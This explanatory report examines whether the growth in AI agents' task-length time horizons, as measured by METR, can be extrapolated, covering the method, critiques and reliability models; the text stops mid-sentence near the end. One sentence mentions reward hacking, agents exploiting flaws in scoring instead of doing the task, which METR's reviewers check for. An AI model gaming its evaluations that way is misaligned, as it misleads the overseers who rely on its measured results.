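# Can the growth in AI agents' task length be extrapolated? What drives it and what could limit it

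## What the time horizon measures and what extrapolating it assumes

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. On METR's tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the horizon of the best model measured rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026.

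On a logarithmic scale, these readings lie near a straight line, which means the horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when agents will be able to finish a week's or a month's work. Larger training runs, new kinds of training, more computation at run time, better algorithms and, lately, help from AI systems with the research itself may all have lengthened the horizon. How far forecasters can trust the line depends on how much each factor contributed and how long each can keep growing.

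### From timed humans to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, short enough to measure the ability of the weak models of 2019. One three-second task is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, with a thirtyfold gain as the target.

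METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The original data came from more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Where METR had no usable times, it relied on expert estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in the enlarged 2026 suite have estimated lengths.

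In the original study, each agent attempted each task eight times. The current procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six attempts. The model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and token budgets (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which models read and write). A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure, and people check suspicious successes for reward hacking, where the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

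Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

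An example with two made-up data points shows how the horizon is calculated. Suppose an agent passes 77% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 23% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. As log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, those rates are about +1.2 and −1.2. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, which is $\beta$. They reach zero, or 50% success, after two doublings, so the 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% success rate has log-odds of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $1.39/0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has a 7% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

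A real fit uses the results on every task in the suite to find the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the successes and failures, with less weight on each member of a large family of similar tasks. The fivefold gap between the two horizons in the example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. The horizons also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

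Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon more generally. Let $p(t)$ be an agent's average chance of success over tasks of human time $t$, drawn from some stated distribution of tasks. Provided $p$ falls as $t$ grows, the horizon at success rate $q$ is the value of $t$ at which $p(t) = q$. The logistic curve is only one way of estimating $p$. Because the distribution of tasks is part of the definition, the same agent can have very different horizons on different kinds of task.

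### What the number is not

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. A series of short tasks also does not count as a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

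The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for agents. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human in the comparison is also a skilled newcomer to the project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon therefore means something like the work a contractor does on the first day, which an experienced employee might finish in a morning.

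For similar reasons, the horizon does not measure the share of a job that an agent can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to estimate the gap. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark horizons were converted from a different scale.

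That other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Like METR's method, it draws on item-response theory, the statistics of school and aptitude tests, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the ECI does not tie its score to any outside quantity such as human time. This lets it cover many benchmarks but makes the score harder to interpret. A high ECI score does not show that a model can do an employee's job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

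### The record from 2025 to late 2026

After estimating each model's time horizon, Kwa and colleagues calculated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, they found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

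The slope of this line is more certain than the height of any point on it. If METR had overstated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and on a logarithmic scale the line would shift up but keep the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times in the calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

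In January 2026 METR changed the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of those. It also re-estimated 14 models. The doubling times, in days, depend both on the suite and on how far back the line begins:

| Models in the fit | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
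|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 (original readings for models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The original suite gives 196 days here rather than 207 because METR had by then added 2025 models. On the new suite, older models scored lower and newer ones higher, which makes the trend line steeper. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks and are not independent replications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

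In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because even the enlarged suite had too few tasks of that length. A new set of longer and harder tasks followed on 20 November 2026. Using these tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

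The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. The update also included more open-ended work, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

### What the doubling times imply

If a horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

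$$h = h_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, in November 2026, it would be about 7 hours at the slower rate and about 47 hours at the faster one.

The reported figure of 27 hours falls between them. If both measurements came from the same task suite, growth from one hour to 27 would be 4.75 doublings of 4.2 months each. But the one-hour figure comes from the old tasks and the 27-hour figure from new, harder ones. If an agent finds the new tasks harder than old tasks of the same length, its measured horizon will be shorter, so the change in tasks may explain some of the gap between 27 and 47 hours. The same caution applies to the doubling times. 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is faster than the 131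 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 but slower than its 89 days for models since 2024. No one can tell from those three numbers alone whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

Kwa and colleagues used one month of human work, 167 hours, as a reference point. New employees tend to become worth their salary after about that long, so an agent with that horizon might be able to pick up the background to a project as a new colleague does. Reaching 167 hours from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that takes about 18 months, until mid-2028. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it takes a little over nine months, until September 2027. The original paper's central estimate was mid-2029. Even the slower rate now gives an earlier date, because the starting point is much higher than the original trend predicted.

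Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly such a calculation can go wrong. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, set a median forecast of 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, but it comes from different tasks, so it cannot settle whether the forecast was good.

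### Extending a line and forecasting from causes

METR's method does not require time horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian stress that it estimates the horizons without using release dates. The exponential trend appears only when someone plots those estimates against release dates, so it is a striking finding about the past, but it does not explain why the horizon rose.

Most published extrapolations extend the line and include an explicit statement of what that assumes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits lines to METR's data and extends them to horizons of a working day, week, month and year (8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours), with the caveat that the resulting dates are valid only if the trend continues. Its uncertainty bands come from refitting the line on 10,000 random resamplings of the models. A narrow band shows that the past points lie close to a line, but it doesn't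 show whether the line will bend. Kwa and colleagues say their own sensitivity analysis is limited in the same way. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which account for most of their uncertainty.

A causal forecast starts with the drivers, the inputs and methods whose growth lengthens the time horizon. Four of these drivers are basic concepts in building and running language models.

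Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text using a very large collection of text. It has traditionally used most of the training compute, which is the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, when the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI finds most of the recent acceleration in these same two fields.

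Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. With more of it, an agent can reason for longer, test its work and try again.

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better methods or data. Developers can then train more capable models on the same chips.

To a first approximation, and as long as the drivers act separately, the growth rate of the horizon is a sum:

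$$g_h = \varepsilon_1 g_1 + \varepsilon_2 g_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n g_n$$

Each $g_i$ is the growth rate of one driver, and each $\varepsilon_i$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when that driver rises by 1%. Extending the line means estimating $g_h$ from past horizons and assuming that it will stay the same. A causal forecast requires estimating the terms on the right and how long each can last, which is harder and leaves more room for error, especially where the drivers depend on one another. In that case, one driver may be a bottleneck, meaning that slower growth in it would slow the whole trend even if the others kept pace.

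Kwa and colleagues made a forecast of this kind without numbers. They expected training for agentic work, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed the trend up. Limits on compute growth could slow it, though better algorithms would make up part of the loss. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that the tenfold yearly growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A developer can multiply its RL spending many times over while RL is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, RL spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. Anyone with access to developers' budgets could check RL's share of spending before the time horizon showed any change.

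The two approaches can give quite different dates from the same data. Suppose, for illustration, that one driver supplied half of the recent growth and then stopped growing while the others continued as before. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and an agent with a horizon of one work month would be about 19 months away instead of nine. A forecaster who had identified that driver and its limit could predict the slowdown, while one who had only extended the line would find out from the horizons of later models.

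## How much of the growth depends on the choice of tests

Some of the growth in the time horizon might come from the tasks METR chose, the people it timed or the way it turned the results into a single number, rather than from improvements in what agents can do. A forecaster needs to know how much before dividing the growth among its drivers. Flaws in these choices can distort the level of the horizon or its growth rate, with very different consequences.

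If agents' horizons on real work were always a thirtieth of their horizons on tests, they would grow just as fast but reach every milestone later. A factor of 30 is 4.9 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months the delay would be about 18 months. If the horizon on real work instead took twice as long to double as the horizon on tests, the delay would lengthen every year, and a forecast based on tests would overestimate the horizon on real work by much more in 2030 than in 2027.

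### Too few long tasks

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's task length runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. At the growth rates METR found on the same suite, 3.6 doublings take 11 to 16 months. Cotra says the interval is so wide because the suite has too few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are partly guesswork, and the best agents could already do most of the suite.

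Saturation widens the interval because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. When an agent passes nearly everything, the estimate of where its success rate drops to 50% depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and one lucky result among them can move it by hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

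Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so they add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, an agent would pass all of its runs or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share is 83%. Six runs on one 20-hour task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six different tasks.

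The fitted curve can also give an agent a shorter time horizon when it does better on some tasks. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, points out that a two-parameter curve cannot fit results on easy and hard tasks separately, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes a similar problem with short tasks. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

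Errors in individual measurements affect the trend less, because it is based on many AI models over seven years. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four reasonable statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and finds that they fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### The people behind the human times

Witkin (2026) argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's data on how long tasks take humans are too poor to support any conclusion. For HCAST, the largest part of the original suite, METR recruited engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It used 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, or about three per task. It paid people by the hour, so slower workers earned more, and it gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to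 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

Most of these faults would make the horizon look longer than it is. METR accepts that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. Defenders of the chart usually add that a constant error would not change its slope.

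Witkin replies that the error is unlikely to be constant. A specialist might save no time on a one-minute task but a lot on an eight-hour one. The true task lengths would then differ less than METR's estimates do, and the horizon would have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

By a rough calculation, a bias of this kind could roughly halve the growth rate, but the horizon would still double about twice a year. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings. If specialists were five times as fast on eight-hour tasks and no faster on one-minute tasks, the true increase would be 6.6 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.9 months. If they were 18 times as fast on the eight-hour tasks, the largest gap that Kwa and colleagues found between maintainers and contractors, the true doubling time would be 6.8 months.

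ErnestScribbler tested part of Witkin's argument in November 2026. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no human completed. The intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14% and the doubling times barely changed, although Witkin had expected realistic error bars on the human times to be enormous.

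The level of the horizons is much less certain than their growth rate. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth at the recent pace. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. This correction goes against Witkin's view that the horizons are too long.

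Another possible bias is that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. If it happened, METR would have underestimated the length of its long tasks relative to its short ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. This bias would be in the opposite direction to the one Witkin describes, and nobody outside METR can yet say which is larger.

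Memorised solutions to the test tasks would make the trend steeper only if later models had memorised more of them than earlier models. This is plausible because later models train on newer text, but measuring it would require testing several generations of models on tasks that have never been public.

The growth rate also depends on whether the horizon accounts for human failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference arises because the new horizon is the task length at which the model's falling success rate crosses the humans' falling success rate. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. METR's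 *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* explains that METR leaves human success rates out of its main measure because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models.

### Beyond software

One reader commented on Witkin's article that METR had already found similar trends outside its own tasks. METR made that comparison in July 2025 using nine existing benchmarks, which it chose because they had public scores for many models and some evidence of how long the questions take people.

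For several of the benchmarks, METR had only a model's overall score. It then assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite, and worked out which horizon would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method. METR found large differences between domains:

| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
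|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Not comparable, different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Agents' task length was much shorter on computer-use tests but grew at about the same rate. The gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling these agents were about two years behind. Some of the gap may have come from poor tools. On one of the two computer-use benchmarks, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

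The growth rate can also differ between domains. Self-driving improved several times more slowly than the others, and it was the only one for which METR had data from outside a benchmark. This one case is weak evidence, especially because self-driving depends on cameras and traffic, but METR itself suspects that progress is faster on benchmarks than elsewhere. Benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may choose fields where they expect models to improve soon.

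In some domains, task length only weakly predicts difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues (2026), who used thousands of workers' evaluations and found that how long a task takes people poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of job tasks. A time horizon may therefore be the wrong measure for much of the economy.

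### Messy tasks and judgment

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues note that a program scores the result, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. They broke these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or more on them.

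Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Witkin notes that no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. It is strong evidence about how well agents perform on messy tasks, but Kwa and colleagues found that agents had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves.

That reassurance applies only to a narrow range of messiness, because a program can score even the messiest of these tasks. Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use, and METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

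The November 2026 update moved further away from tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people at the scoring. One likely reason is that success in such work is too poorly defined, or takes too long to confirm, to train models on it with reinforcement learning. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

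Neither result gives a growth rate. If a test counts only useful evaluation designs, a model can improve a great deal and still score zero, so we can't tell from a score of zero whether progress is rapid or absent. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but we won't know whether they are improving as fast as on checkable tasks until several generations of models have attempted the same open-ended work.

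### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal progress

Lewis's main objection would apply even if METR had perfect human times and a representative set of tasks. Saying that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

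On METR's suite, the horizon doubles with roughly every six-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks a model completes, so a steady rise in that share appears as exponential growth in the horizon. The same models form a much straighter line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis thinks the two trends show the same progress on different scales.

Lewis suggests that task length grows exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, from seconds to recall a multiplication table to weeks with textbooks for a doctoral exam question. A model that improves steadily will then complete tasks whose human times grow exponentially. Treating hours as units of capability gives absurd results. The update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719, would count as a larger advance than all previous progress in AI.

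This objection matters less for these forecasts than it first appears. A prediction that agents will complete month-long tasks by a certain date is about human hours, which have equal intervals and a true zero. The exponential pattern also comes from the data. METR compared exponential, straight-line and hyperbolic curves for models released up to early 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Nguyen and Fithian, who cite Lewis among the critics, do not challenge the exponential growth.

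Their own analysis does show that equal steps on the chart can require unequal amounts of improvement. They used passes and failures to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems, then compared that difficulty with the time humans need for the task. Difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

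In March 2026, METR thought it fairly unlikely that the estimates would move outside their error bars if a task's difficulty were not tied strictly to the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fell outside those error bars for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but the choice of method made almost no difference for the strongest models.

The same irregularity could appear at longer task lengths, where no one has measured it yet, and extrapolating the trend assumes that it won't. If week-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for agents than day-long ones, the horizon will jump with little improvement in the models. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall even while the models keep improving.

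Lewis also argues that the tests change along with the models they are supposed to measure, because benchmark designers want tasks that separate current models from one another. This could explain why growth appears to speed up in 2024. The easiest quarter of METR's suite is single-step tasks, while most of the rest comes from HCAST, whose tasks require a chain of steps. The trend steepens at about the point where models finish the single-step tasks and move on to the multi-step ones. If HCAST separates models more sharply than the single-step tasks do, steady progress would look like acceleration.

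The choice of tests may also have contributed to the apparent acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers began releasing models trained to reason. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but the choice of tests may have affected those results too. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, did not show the acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

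If Lewis is right about 2024, agents' faster growth since then on tasks lasting minutes to hours would still be real, and a forecaster could use it for similar tasks. But it would no longer be evidence that the underlying rate of progress had changed, so it would give no reason to expect growth to speed up again.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build agents can see how their agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how agents are affecting the company's own research and shows that their performance is uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeed 79% of the time when checking on training runs,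 but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

"Success" here may also include human help, whereas METR's agents work alone. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Naam used OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to compare benchmark and internal horizons at 80% success. For the companies' own models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

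One of the three objections Naam responds to is that a modest error in the Epoch Capabilities Index becomes a large one when the index is converted to hours. But a gap of 33 times is five doublings, so it would still be 17 times if the conversion were wrong by a whole doubling.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so no one can repeat the calculation for its agents. The objection weakens the ratios of 133 and 177, which may compare one company's best model with work by other companies' models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which use the same models on both sides.

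The objection about impossible tasks has more force. Researchers sometimes delegate work that no one could finish, because data are missing or the idea is wrong, whereas METR tries to make its tasks solvable. If a share $u$ of tasks is impossible at every length, an agent's overall success rate is

$$P_{\text{work}}(t) = (1-u)\,P_{\text{solvable}}(t)$$

If 15% of the tasks are impossible ($u$ = 15%), an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the solvable ones to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's usually are, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of five and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% on tasks of any length.

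OpenAI's figures look somewhat like this. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, which is about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, compared with the usual four to six times on METR's suite. Converting Naam's gap for OpenAI to 50% success shrinks it from 33 times to between 10 and 20 times. Impossible tasks may therefore explain part of the gap, but real work still appears much harder for agents than tests of the same length.

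Naam also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continued, METR's growth rate, like its level, would not carry over to real work, and this would be a far more serious problem for forecasts than the difference in level.

But four months covers only slightly more than one doubling at the recent pace, and OpenAI's researchers do not delegate the same tasks from month to month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes agents handling increasingly complex work and succeeding more often. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder three-hour tasks, so the success rate on three-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents get better. OpenAI or Google could remove this effect by keeping a fixed sample of past tasks, including those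 that agents failed, and running each new model on it.

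## How small gains in reliability become much longer tasks

An AI model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can finish much longer tasks, because a long task has many points at which it can fail. This may explain why agents' time horizons have grown exponentially while their scores on many short tests have risen only a few points at a time.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis to METR's results. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things such as patients, machine parts or radioactive atoms last. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the risk that something that has lasted until now will fail in the next moment. In Ord's model an agent's hazard rate is constant, so each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a human, carries the same risk of failure.

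Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the 50% horizon in steps:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{\ln(p)}$$

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
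| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When $p$ is close to one, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, $1-p$, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look small on a test of single steps, but it makes the length of task the model can finish ten times longer.

The same model works without dividing the task into steps. If $t$ is the human time a task takes and $h$ is the 50% horizon, then

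$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon $h$ is now a half-life. However much work an agent has already completed, it has a 50% chance of completing another $h$. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

On this model, METR's latest figure of 27 hours means that an agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of human work. To reach a horizon of one work month (167 hours), it would have to cut that chance to about 0.4%.

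Ord drew this curve over METR's data for six agents and judged by eye that it fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two. He called for a formal statistical test.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon ($\ln(0.5)/\ln(0.8)$), whatever its half-life. METR's data can be used to test this.

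The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger than predicted. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. The ratio was about five across all the models that Kwa and colleagues studied, and about 14 in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

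That last figure was partly due to a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Until March 2026, the procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered nearly all models' 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so the ratio between them is now about 11.

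Even the corrected ratio depends heavily on a few failures on very easy tasks. METR found that removing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks shortens its 50% horizon by a quarter and almost doubles its 80% horizon, to just over two hours. The ratio then falls to between four and five. Errors in the human times also inflate the ratio. METR's rough correction for them would lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. On its own, this would reduce Opus 4.6's ratio from 11 to between six and seven, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

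There is decent evidence that the half-life model is too simple, and much weaker evidence that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened since 2025. The size of this gap affects how long people will wait for agents they can rely on. If the horizons double every 3.6 months and the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, agents reach any given task length at 80% success about six months after they reach it at 50%. If the ratio is 11, the delay is about a year.

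### Better recovery, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks

A ratio above 3.1 means that success falls quickly over short tasks and then more slowly over long ones. One possible reason is that an agent's risk of failing declines as it works. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale $s$ stretches the whole curve, and the shape $k$ sets how the hazard rate, the risk of failure per minute, changes as the task goes on. The curve is Ord's half-life model when $k$ is 1, and the hazard rate falls over time when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the work done so far doubles, and the 50% horizon is 6.6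 times as long as the 80% horizon.

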